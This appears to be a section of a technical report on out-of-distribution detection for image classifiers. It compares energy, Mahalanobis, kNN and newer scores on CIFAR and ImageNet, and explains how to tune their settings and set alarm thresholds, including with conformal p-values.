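| OOD set | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | kNN |
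|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 54.99 | 55.72 | 97.00 | 59.77 |
| SUN (scenes) | 70.83 | 59.26 | 98.50 | 68.88 |
| Places | 73.99 | 64.92 | 98.40 | 78.15 |
| Textures | 68.00 | 53.72 | 55.80 | 10.90 |
| Average | 66.95 | 58.41 | 87.43 | 54.68 |
| Average AUROC | 81.99 | 86.17 | 55.47 | 84.37 |

(The four kNN figures actually average 54.43, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

The kNN score had the lowest average FPR95 only because of its result on the texture set. On the other three sets it averaged 68.9%, worse than both energy (60.0%) and the MSP baseline (66.6%). Energy also had a higher overall AUROC than kNN. These results support using kNN to detect images of surfaces and patterns, but not as a general replacement for energy on ImageNet, and kNN was further behind in some later studies.

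The comparison with Mahalanobis is much more one-sided. Mahalanobis accepted almost every image from the three other sets, and kNN also beat it on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. With that model, FPR95 on iNaturalist was 7.3% for kNN and 17.6% for Mahalanobis, and on Places it was 56.5% for kNN and 84.1% for Mahalanobis. But the plain Mahalanobis score varies greatly from one ViT to another, as the previous section showed.

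Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, tested the version that averages the distances to the nearest neighbours, using 10 of them, and compared it with both Mahalanobis scores. The figures are AUROC, in per cent:

| Network | ID and OOD data | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | kNN, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Transformer | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 96.9 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
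| Swin Transformer | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 92.7 | 87.0 | 93.2 | 93.9 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 78.6 | 69.9 | 83.4 | 80.4 |

Here kNN did well on near-OOD pairs, where it is supposed to be weak, although relative Mahalanobis beat it on the last pair. Kuan and Mueller also appended the predicted class probabilities to the features before the search. This changed AUROC by at most about a tenth of a point, probably because the probabilities are computed from the features.

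### The headline gain needs a contrastive network

The abstract of the 2022 paper reports a 24.77-point reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet, from 63.24% with a Mahalanobis detector to 38.47% with the nearest-neighbour score. Both detectors used a network trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

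| ID dataset | Training | Mahalanobis | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 37.94 | 29.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 16.52 | 11.07 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 87.43 | 54.68 |
| ImageNet | Contrastive | 63.24 | 38.47 |

Contrastive training improved both kNN and Mahalanobis by a wide margin. This makes sense for kNN, since tighter classes put familiar images closer together and leave more empty space around them. The contrastive network also separated the harder OOD sets fairly well. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, FPR95 was 38.8% for kNN and 45.5% for Mahalanobis.

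None of this helps someone with an ordinary finished classifier, because they would have to train a new, contrastive network, which in this case took 700 passes over ImageNet. The contrastive training also accounts for most of the 18 points by which the paper says kNN beats the best baseline on ImageNet. That baseline is ODIN on the ordinary network, with an FPR95 of 56.48%, and kNN on the same network beat it by less than two points.

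### Combining neighbours with other scores

Several later methods try to correct the weakness on near-OOD images. Park and colleagues multiply the energy score by a similarity to the nearest training examples:

S(x) = energy(x) · average over the k neighbours of energy(x_i) · cos(z, z_i)

The search ranks stored examples by the product of their own energy score and their cosine similarity to the input, so it prefers examples the classifier is sure about. The energy factor lowers the score of the fox between cats and dogs, and the similarity factor lowers the score of an input far from everything. They call the method NNGuide and run it with k = 10 and 1% of the training images. On ImageNet, averaged over five OOD sets, FPR95 was:

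| Network | Energy | Mahalanobis | kNN | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 42.7 | 27.8 |
| MobileNet | 88.7 | 64.9 | 74.2 | 65.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 38.4 | 39.3 | 54.5 | 34.2 |
| RegNet | 24.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 | 16.5 |

NNGuide outperformed both of the scores it combines on all four networks, beating kNN by up to 15 points on ResNet-50 and up to 20 on the ViT. Anyone who already stores features for kNN can add it with almost no overhead.

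*COMBOOD* adds together a kNN score and a Mahalanobis score. The kNN score uses the usual features scaled to length 1, while the Mahalanobis score uses the largest and smallest activations in each layer, which restores some of the information about magnitude that scaling removes. On CIFAR-100, this raised AUROC on far-OOD images from 82.4% to 85.9% but lowered it on near-OOD images from 80.2% to 78.8%. The method still needs tuning, because it adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix and chooses that constant using AUROC values from test data.

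Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, change the stored features rather than the score. For each feature, they compute how far the training values typically fall from their mean, and pull any value beyond a given percentile back to the limit. The user must choose this percentile. The change keeps unfamiliar inputs from passing as in-distribution because they lie near extreme training examples. On ImageNet, it lowered kNN's FPR95 on iNaturalist by 5.65 points.

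### Replacing the stored examples with summaries

Other recent methods replace the search with a more compact description of each class, without assuming a Gaussian. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) measure how much adding the new input would increase a class's diversity. Their simplified form needs only the main direction of each class's length-1 features. The larger the angle between the input and that direction, the more novel the input. The detector combines the novelty scores for the most probable classes, weighting each by its predicted probability.

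On CIFAR-10 the new score improved only slightly on kNN, with an average FPR95 of 26.9% against 27.5%. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the gain was larger, with an FPR95 of 39.0% against 53.3% for kNN and 45.1% for relative Mahalanobis on length-1 features. The kNN score was still the best of the twelve methods on textures. Pasarkar and Dieng choose the new score's three settings using images of random noise, and they acknowledge that noise may not resemble the inputs a deployed system receives.

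#### Bounding boxes

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, summarise the training data with boxes:

1. Split the training images of each class into clusters. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of images.
2. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value of every monitored quantity. These ranges form a box.
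3. For a new input, count how many quantities fall outside each box of a class, and keep the smallest count.
4. Average these counts over the classes, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

Suppose a box allows 0.1 to 0.3 for one quantity, 0.4 to 0.6 for a second and 0 to 0.2 for a third. An input with values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 has two values outside their ranges, so its count is 2. A variant adds up how far outside the ranges the values fall, which gives 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. In both versions, a higher number means a more unusual input, the opposite of this report's convention.

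The monitored quantities include the length-1 features. In convolutional networks, they also include each channel's lowest value, highest value and share of image positions where it is active, taken from some earlier layers. The table gives the counting version's AUROC on OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets, in that order.

| ID dataset and network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | kNN | Bounding boxes |
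|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.2 / 89.7 | 89.8 / 92.2 | 90.6 / 93.0 | 90.7 / 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 80.0 / 88.7 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 55.4 / 74.3 | 77.0 / 86.4 | 71.1 / 90.2 | 78.6 / 95.1 |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 79.0 / 92.6 | 80.1 / 92.6 | 74.1 / 90.8 | 82.3 / 92.0 |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin-T | 75.2 / 91.5 | 78.3 / 92.3 | 71.6 / 89.4 | 83.0 / 93.0 |

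The boxes beat kNN everywhere except on CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, where the two perform about the same. On the two transformers, the boxes beat kNN by 8 and 11 points on near-OOD inputs.

The boxes may explain only part of the method's performance. On CIFAR, Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the method with only the features that kNN uses and without weighting by class probabilities. It scored 90.0% on near-OOD data and 92.5% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, and 79.6% and 83.5% for CIFAR-100, all within about a point of kNN. Adding the earlier layers raised the far-OOD score on CIFAR-100 to 88.0% but lowered the near-OOD score to 77.5%. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the probability weighting alone added about three points on both kinds of OOD data.

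The method's user must choose which layers to monitor and how to cluster, among other settings. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not tune these choices on OpenOOD's validation data, but they monitored two earlier layers per block on CIFAR and only one layer on ImageNet. The method is not the strongest post-hoc detector on every network. On the same ResNet-50, SCALE, which rescales the network's activations before computing the energy, reached 81.4% on near and 96.5% on far out-of-distribution inputs.

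## The settings that remain, and choosing them without outlier data

Besides the threshold, the user must choose a temperature for the energy score, k for the kNN score, and a layer, a normalisation and sometimes a covariance constant for the Mahalanobis score. A user who has OOD examples can try several settings and keep the best. Otherwise, the user needs defaults that work across networks, or a way to compare settings using ID data alone.

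### The energy temperature

Liu and colleagues fixed the temperature T in the energy score at 1, because raising it from 1 to 1,000 made the scores of ID and OOD images harder to tell apart. They had some reason to expect the opposite, since a higher temperature had helped ODIN.

The energy formula given earlier explains the result. If S_T(x) is the score at temperature T, and T is large compared with the logits, then

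S_T(x) ≈ T · log K + z̄ + Var(z) / (2T)

where z̄ is the average logit and Var(z) is the variance of the K logits. The first term is the same for every input. The second tells the detector little, because ordinary training tends to keep the average logit close to zero. That leaves the spread of the logits, divided by 2T. Suppose a familiar image has logits of 9, −3 and −6, and an unfamiliar one has 3, −1 and −2. At T = 1 their scores differ by about 6. At T = 1,000 they differ by about 0.02, and adding 0.05 to each of the unfamiliar image's logits reverses the ranking.

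As T falls towards 0, the largest logit dominates and the score turns into MaxLogit. The 2020 sweep found that raising T above 1 does harm, but it didn't test lower values, so it doesn't show that 1 is best. A better argument for T = 1 is that the cross-entropy loss uses that temperature when it sets the scale of the logits in training. This scale matters because multiplying every logit and T by the same number leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, so only the size of T relative to the logits affects the ranking.

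### The layer and the normalisation

The Mahalanobis score usually uses the penultimate layer. Lee and colleagues (2018) gained a lot from earlier layers, but they used OOD or adversarial images to weight them. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) applied a different method, RAS, to each layer of a ResNet in turn. RAS edits activations and is described at the end of this section. Another layer did noticeably better than the penultimate one only on CIFAR-10, and it was a batch-normalisation layer inside the fourth block. This evidence is indirect for the Mahalanobis score, but it doesn't suggest that a user without OOD data should use an earlier layer.

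The ID-only checks described earlier can guide the choice between original and length-1 features, and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage removes the need to choose a covariance constant. A user can therefore fix all three Mahalanobis settings without seeing an OOD image. Trying the plain, length-1 and relative versions on an OOD benchmark and reporting the best result would be tuning on OOD data, even though no version has a numerical setting to adjust.

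### The number of neighbours

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k: 1, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000. To choose among them they followed a validation method that Hendrycks and colleagues had used in 2019, in which synthetic images such as noise and scrambled photographs stand in for outliers. The chosen values follow no obvious rule:

| ID dataset | Training images | Chosen k | k as a share of all images | k as a share of one class |
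|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 200 | 0.4% | 40% |
| ImageNet-1K | about 1.28 million | 1,000 | 0.08% | about 78% |

Within one dataset, k should shrink in proportion to the number of stored examples, n. On ImageNet, the best k was 1,000 with all the training images and 10 with a random 1% of them. This is expected because the density estimate behind the score depends on the fraction k/n. For ImageNet, the validation method picked the k that performed best on the test sets. This supports the method, although it is a single case and the network had contrastive training.

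It is less clear how much a poor choice harms detection. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose k between 1 and 500 in three ways, using noise images, adversarial images or classes held out of training as stand-in outliers. On CIFAR-10, the three AUROCs were within about 0.1 points of one another on every OOD set; on CIFAR-100, they differed by less than half a point.

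The gap in their table is far larger for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With iNaturalist as the OOD set, kNN reaches 63.8% when k is chosen using noise images and 86.0% when it is chosen using held-out classes. The noise row may be a misprint, because on all five OOD sets it is within 0.25 points of a kNN result for MobileNet, a much weaker network for this purpose. In another of the paper's tables, the ReAct and ASH rows for MobileNet also appear to be swapped. When Mondal and colleagues varied the number of held-out classes, the resulting choices of k changed ResNet-50's AUROC on iNaturalist by less than a point. The 22-point gap is therefore weak evidence that kNN is sensitive to the choice of k.

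### Which scores are free of hyperparameters?

Guglielmo and Masana class both the energy and Mahalanobis scores as free of hyperparameters. That is fair for energy at T = 1, where no choice affects the ranking. It is also fair for Mahalanobis if the user commits in advance to the penultimate layer, one normalisation and a covariance estimate that needs no constant. Published Mahalanobis results do not always meet those conditions.

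The kNN score does not qualify because it requires a choice of k, but in practice it is still easy to use without outliers. A rough value of k seems to reduce performance only slightly on CIFAR, and a published value can be adapted to a smaller sample of the same data by scaling it with the size of the store. Choosing k is harder for a new dataset, for which the table above gives no formula.

### Why tuning on OOD images inflates results

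Suppose a detector has two possible settings. Setting A reaches an AUROC of 95% on house numbers and 60% on scenes, while setting B reaches 70% and 90%. A researcher who tunes separately for each OOD set will report 95% and 90%, an average of 92.5%. Reaching that average in deployment would require knowing which kind of OOD image was coming and switching settings to match. A deployed detector has to use one setting for all inputs, so its average would be at most 80%.

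A smaller bias remains even if all the settings are equally good. Each measurement has random error, so the highest of many tends to overstate the true performance.

OpenOOD v1.5 reduces both problems by tuning once for each ID dataset, on images from classes that do not appear in the OOD tests. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, who are not the team behind NNGuide, followed this protocol and give the numbers:

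| ID dataset | ID validation images | OOD validation images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 1,000, taken from the test set | 1,000 from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet | 5,000, taken from the official validation set | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

The tuning and test outliers are separated by class but not by source. Other images from Tiny ImageNet serve as a near-OOD test set for CIFAR, and other images from OpenImage-O serve as a far-OOD test set for ImageNet. The tuning images therefore share a collection method, and often a style and resolution, with some of the test images. A user who doesn't know the source of the unfamiliar inputs lacks this information when tuning.

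Mondal and colleagues tuned several detectors on different OOD sets from the OpenOOD benchmark, using a DenseNet and a ResNet-18. The FPR95 of a single detector varied enough with the tuning set to change the detectors' ranking. Their comparison of stand-in outliers shows which methods are most sensitive to this choice. The figures below are AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. ReAct, ASH, VRA and PLF all edit the features before computing the energy, but VRA and PLF use more adjustable functions to do so.

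| Detector | Settings tuned | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 1 | 76.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| ReAct | 1 | 69.8% | 75.1% | 78.2% |
| ASH | 1 | 78.4% | 79.2% | 76.5% |
| VRA | 3 | 61.1% | 75.1% | 77.4% |
| PLF | 7 | 65.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |

Many settings separate noise well because it is easy to recognise, so tuning on noise gives little guidance about harder images. The two detectors with several settings lose more than 13 points when tuned on noise instead of held-out classes. Having only one setting reduces this loss but doesn't always prevent it. ReAct loses eight points, while ASH does slightly better with noise than with held-out classes.

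### Holding out classes

The third column of results comes from the tuning method that Mondal and colleagues propose. It makes outliers out of the training data:

1. Pick some classes at random and remove them.
2. Train a new network, with the same architecture, on the classes that remain.
3. Treat images of the removed classes as OOD for that network, and measure how well the detector finds them with various settings.
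4. Repeat with other random choices of classes, and average the results.
5. Apply the settings with the best average to the original classifier.

The outliers are realistic in that they are photographs of real objects the new network has never learned, collected in the same way as the ID images. But they are all near-OOD, so tuning on them tends to favour near-OOD detection. Compared with OpenOOD's own tuning, holding out classes lowered far-OOD AUROC for all five detectors on both ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset) and ImageNet-1K, while near-OOD AUROC rose slightly in eight of the ten cases. For PLF on ImageNet-1K, near-OOD AUROC rose from 76.8% to 78.1% and far-OOD AUROC fell from 95.3% to 91.9%. OpenOOD's tuning tends to favour far-OOD detection on ImageNet because its validation images come from a far-OOD collection.

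For kNN, the two kinds of tuning differed by less than 0.4 points in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, far-OOD detection on ImageNet-200, tuning with held-out classes did 1.7 points worse.

Mondal and colleagues also have to set the number of classes to remove, and they choose the number that gives the best detection on freshly sampled held-out images. That comparison is questionable because changing the number of removed classes changes the difficulty of the task as well as the quality of the tuning. The choice matters little for kNN, however. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, removing 50 to 300 classes gave average AUROCs between 82.4% and 82.6%.

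The greater obstacle is the extra training. The experiments needed 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each architecture on ImageNet-1K. The deployed classifier keeps its weights, but the user needs the full training set, a working training recipe and a lot of computing time. Anyone who chose a post-hoc detector to avoid training has little to gain from this method, at least for a detector with one setting.

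### Masking logits

A cheaper source of stand-in outliers is the classifier's output. Park and colleagues call their method AutoFold, and use it to set the one adjustable quantity in a detector called FOLD. FOLD measures the curvature of the energy, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the features move. Because the final layer is linear, the curvature has a simple form:

curvature = p₁‖w₁‖² + … + p_K‖w_K‖² − ‖p₁w₁ + … + p_K w_K‖²

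Here w_k is the final layer's weight vector for class k, and p_k is the predicted probability of that class. The expression is the variance of the weight vectors under these probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and large when the probability is divided among classes with very different weights. A higher value therefore suggests an OOD input.

Before computing the probabilities, FOLD divides the features by ‖f‖^α, the same partial scaling that Janiak and colleagues applied to the Mahalanobis score. The best α depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, full scaling (α = 1) raised AUROC from 89.7% to 92.5%. On ImageNet-200, it lowered AUROC from 87.8% to 62.2%, while a smaller α raised it to 88.7%. Mahalanobis and kNN can use length-1 features because they recompute their means or stored examples from the scaled features. FOLD passes the scaled features to a final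 layer trained on longer ones, which probably makes the logits too small to distinguish a thousand or even 200 classes.

AutoFold chooses α in three steps:

1. Take a labelled ID image and compute its FOLD score.
2. Set the logit of its correct class to minus infinity, and compute the score again from the remaining logits.
3. Choose the α, out of 100 values, that best separates the original scores from the masked ones.

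For example, logits of 9, 3 and 2 give the first class a probability of 99.7%. Masking that class leaves logits of 3 and 2, with probabilities of 73% and 27%. The masked output resembles what a classifier might produce for an object from a class it was not trained on, and creating it requires no new network or extra image.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over OpenOOD's test sets. The middle column shows results with α chosen using the OOD validation images. The kNN results come from OpenOOD, which also allows tuning on those images.

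| ID dataset | kNN | FOLD, tuned on OOD images | AutoFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.7% | 81.9% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.5% | 88.7% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | 82.6% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Average | 86.2% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

When its settings are chosen without OOD images, FOLD loses one point on average, which erases its lead over kNN. Park and colleagues describe the automatic choice as near-optimal and plot it for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, the two datasets where FOLD loses least. On CIFAR-100, it loses more than two points.

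This may be because masking changes the logits but not the features, so a masked image has the same feature length as the original. The best α depends partly on whether real OOD images have longer or shorter features than ID images, a difference that masked images do not reproduce. The method also cannot choose k for kNN or a normalisation for Mahalanobis, because their scores do not use the logits and so masking does not change them.

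### What the extensions add

Most newer detectors build on one of the three basic scores, and most add settings:

| Extension | Change to the basic score | Main settings added |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Caps each feature before computing the energy | The cap |
| ASH | Removes the smallest features before computing the energy | The share removed |
| ViM | Subtracts a feature residual from the energy | Number of main directions; weight of the residual |
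| NNGuide | Multiplies the energy by similarity to stored examples | k; share of training images stored |
| *COMBOOD* | Adds a kNN score to a Mahalanobis score | k; covariance constant |
| *TriScore* | Blends energy with two tests of stability | Eight or more fixed choices |

#### Clipping and pruning

ReAct replaces every feature above a cap b with b. This is meant to stop an unfamiliar image from driving a few features to extreme values, which can produce a large logit and a misleadingly high energy score. The cap is usually a percentile of the features on ID data, but someone still has to choose the percentile. ReAct can also help kNN. Sun and colleagues found that adding it lowered FPR95 from 38.5% to 26.5% on their contrastive ImageNet network.

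The premise does not hold everywhere. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each image's features by size and compared the averages for ID and OOD images. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the largest features of OOD images were indeed larger than those of ID images. On CIFAR-10 they were smaller, so a cap has less to correct.

ASH sets the smallest features of each image to zero, up to a chosen percentile p. One version leaves the remaining features unchanged, another sets them to a single value, and a third (ASH-S) multiplies them by exp(Q/Q_p), where Q is the sum of all the features and Q_p the sum of those kept. Suppose the features are 6, 3, 1 and 0, and p removes half of them. Then Q is 10, Q_p is 9 and the multiplier is about 3.0, so the final layer receives roughly 18.2, 9.1, 0 and 0. SCALE multiplies every feature by the same factor as ASH-S and removes none.

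This arithmetic assumes that features are never negative. With features of 6, 3, −4 and −4.5, Q drops to 0.5 and the multiplier to about 1.06. If the negative features outweigh the positive ones, the multiplier falls below 1 and shrinks the features it should amplify. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, and eight can have negative features in the penultimate layer. They trace the failures of ASH-S and SCALE on ConvNeXt and ViT models to this problem. Even when all features are positive, p affects whether pruning or scaling separates the images better, so it is hard to set by reasoning alone.

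#### Combining two kinds of evidence

ViM addresses the problem described earlier, that the logits don't reflect some directions in feature space. It finds the main directions along which the training features vary, then computes the residual, the part of a new input's feature vector that lies outside them. The score is the energy score minus a weight times the length of the residual, so an input with confident logits can still get a low score if its residual is large. The user has to choose how many main directions to use, and the weight has to put the energy score and the residual length on a common scale.

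NNGuide multiplies its two kinds of evidence, while *COMBOOD* adds them:

score = −√n · log r_k + log p(g)

Here r_k is the kNN distance, n is the number of features, and p(g) is a Gaussian density fitted to g, the largest and smallest activations in each layer. The factor √n is a weight, although the paper presents the plain sum as a way to avoid arbitrary weights. If the first term were the logarithm of the kNN density estimate, its factor would be n − 1. With 512 features, that is 511, while √n is about 23. The score therefore gives the kNN distance much less influence than a product of the two densities would.

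The covariance constant C is easier to interpret in *COMBOOD* than in most Mahalanobis detectors because *COMBOOD* standardises each activation to a variance of 1. Setting C = 1 therefore doubles every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix and halves every correlation. That may well be a sensible default, but *COMBOOD* chose it using test data, so the results do not show how the method performs when the user has to set C without that data.

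#### Fixed constants in place of tuning

*TriScore* takes a different approach and fixes all its settings in advance. It computes three numbers for each input:

- The first is the energy after subtracting each class's average logit.
- The second estimates how far the features would have to move before the prediction changed. It divides the lead of the top logit over the average of the next four by the rate at which that lead changes with the features. With a lead of 4, a rate of 2 gives a distance of 2, and a rate of 8 gives a distance of only 0.5.
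- The third measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped.

The detector expresses each score as standard deviations from its ID average, then takes a weighted average of the three. A score that exceeds a fixed percentile of its ID values gets extra weight. If one score exceeds its percentile by 1.2 standard deviations and the other two stay within theirs, its weight rises from a third to 79%.

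Calibration uses at most 5,000 ID images and no outliers. It also sets two temperatures, each either 0.5 or 1, by choosing the pair that makes the three numbers least correlated on ID data. The design still contains three percentiles, a constant that controls how sharp the blending is, the number of competing logits, the choice of layer and the two image changes. These are preset, so users need not tune them, but a different classifier might need other settings. On ResNet-50 and RegNet, leaving out the third number gave a slightly higher AUROC on standard OOD images.

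The extra complexity brings no advantage on ordinary OOD images. *TriScore* had an average AUROC of 82.7% over four ImageNet classifiers, and seven of the 15 simpler detectors compared did better. On adversarial images, it had the highest average AUROC with all four classifiers, beating the runner-up by 0.5 to 1.7 points. But those images still show ImageNet classes, so they are not OOD in the sense used here, and the attacks targeted the classifier, not the detector. The paper reports that an attacker who targets the detector can defeat it.

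### Editing activations with nothing to tune

Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), the method of Guglielmo and Masana, has the same aim as ReAct and ASH but uses no cap or percentile. In advance, it sorts the features of each ID image from smallest to largest and averages the sorted lists to get a reference profile. For a new input, it replaces each feature with the profile value of the same rank. The final layer then computes the logits, and the detector computes their energy.

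Suppose the profile is 0.2, 1 and 5, and a new input has features of 3, 0.5 and 9. The 0.5 becomes 0.2, the 3 becomes 1 and the 9 becomes 5, so the final layer receives 1, 0.2 and 5. Every input ends up with the same set of numbers, and only their order depends on the input. The detector therefore keeps the features' ranking but not their size, so like Mahalanobis++ it cannot distinguish f from 10f. It also works with negative features, because they can be sorted like any other numbers.

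ImageNet accuracy barely changed, falling from 76.17% to 76.04% with a ResNet-50 and staying the same with a ViT-B/16. The profile needs no labels, and even a small sample of ID images not used in training was enough to improve on plain energy.

| ID dataset and network | Energy, AUROC | Energy with RAS, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 82.1% |
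| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 86.6% |
| ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-B | 59.4% | 84.9% |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 81.5% |

RAS improved detection with the energy score on every network, with by far the largest gains on the two with negative features. Methods tuned on OOD images still did better in some cases. On the ResNet-50, for example, SCALE reached 90.4%, nearly four points more than RAS.

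The same replacement can precede the Mahalanobis score. Guglielmo and Masana compared it with scaling to length 1 on the networks that Müller and Hein had used. The figures are average FPR95:

| ID dataset and network | Plain | Length 1 | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 79.5% | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% | 48.9% |
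| ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-B | 33.6% | 24.3% | 22.1% |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin | 52.4% | 38.9% | 37.6% |

RAS was better than scaling on all five, and it avoided the harm that scaling caused on the ResNet-50. Its advantage over length-1 features was modest except on CIFAR-100, where it lowered FPR95 by a further 23 points.

RAS still requires the user to choose a layer and a score to apply afterwards, and not every score benefits. On ImageNet, applying RAS before ViM lowered AUROC from 84.3% to 82.5%. RAS also raises some feature values and lowers others. On CIFAR-10, the lowering step alone improved energy's AUROC by 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 for the full method. The full method did better on ImageNet, so a user would need OOD images to find the best version for each dataset.

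## Setting the threshold and reading the alarms

ID data is enough to set a threshold that limits how often a detector flags familiar inputs, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out, but trading those false alarms against missed outliers takes OOD data as well. The usual procedure therefore fixes the false-alarm rate and accepts whatever catch rate follows:

1. Set aside n ID inputs that played no part in training the classifier, fitting the detector or choosing its settings.
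2. Score them with the finished detector and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. To accept about 95% of familiar inputs, take the 5th percentile as the threshold λ. With 1,000 inputs, that is the 50th lowest score.
4. Flag any new input that scores below λ.

Reusing the training images in step 1 makes the threshold too strict. In kNN, each training image is its own nearest neighbour. With k = 1, its distance is zero, so the threshold is also zero and the detector flags practically everything new. With k = 50, the image is only one of its own 50 neighbours, and code can exclude it.

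The Mahalanobis score estimates its means and covariance from the training images, so those images lie closer to the fitted clusters than new images from the same distribution do. Suppose the detector is fitted on 5,000 images from ten classes, with 512 Gaussian features. The training images would have an average squared distance of 512 from their class means, while new images from the same distribution would average about 573. A threshold that accepted 95% of the training images would then flag about 60% of the new ones. With 50,000 training images, it would flag about 7%.

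The energy score stores nothing from the training set, but training tends to raise the energy scores of the training images. The features behind the Mahalanobis and kNN scores were also fitted to those images, so skipping an image's own entry in the kNN store does not fully fix the problem.

Even with proper held-out inputs, the threshold depends on which ones were sampled. With n held-out inputs, the standard error of the true acceptance rate is roughly √(0.95 × 0.05 / n), or 0.7 percentage points for n = 1,000. At that sample size, a threshold meant to accept 95% of familiar inputs will usually accept between 93.6% and 96.4%.

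### The conformal version

Conformal testing turns this procedure into one with a guarantee. The main paper on its use for outliers is by Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. For each new input x, the method computes a p-value from the input's rank among the held-out scores:

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores ≤ S(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x if p(x) is at most α, the false-alarm rate the user will tolerate. If x is a familiar input drawn in the same way as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. This bound holds for any score because the argument uses only ranks, so even a detector that catches almost no outliers can satisfy it.

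With 1,000 held-out inputs and α = 5%, the rule flags any input scoring below the 50th-lowest held-out score, as in the procedure above. The "+1" matters in small samples. In the earlier ten-score FPR95 example, the threshold of 4.2 accepted all five ID images, but a sixth ID image would have a one in six chance of scoring below all of them. No p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a detector needs at least 19 held-out inputs to flag anything at α = 5%, and 99 at α = 1%.

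#### One held-out set instead of the average

The guarantee is an average over all the held-out sets a user might have drawn. Bates and colleagues stress that this may not satisfy someone who has only one. The true false-alarm rate varies from set to set, following a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. Bates and colleagues call this rate the false positive rate, but FPR95 measures a different error. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the distribution on images of house numbers. They calibrated a detector on 53 separate sets of 10,000 images, measured each false-alarm rate on the more than 520,000 images left over, and found a spread very close to the predicted one.

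A user who wants more than an average can choose a lower threshold. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, search for the highest rank that keeps the false-alarm rate below a limit with a chosen probability. For a limit of 5% and a probability of 90%, their rule gives the last two columns:

| Held-out inputs | Ordinary threshold | Standard error of the false-alarm rate | Threshold for 90% confidence | Average false-alarm rate at that threshold |
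|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5th lowest score | 2.1 points | 2nd lowest score | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 50th lowest | 0.7 points | 41st lowest | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 500th lowest | 0.2 points | 472nd lowest | 4.7% |

With 100 held-out inputs, the extra confidence requires a much lower threshold, which lets more outliers through. With 1,000, both effects are small, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about that many for most purposes. Stricter targets need more inputs, because the relative error depends on how many fall below the threshold. At α = 1%, only about ten of 1,000 do, so the standard error is roughly a third of the rate.

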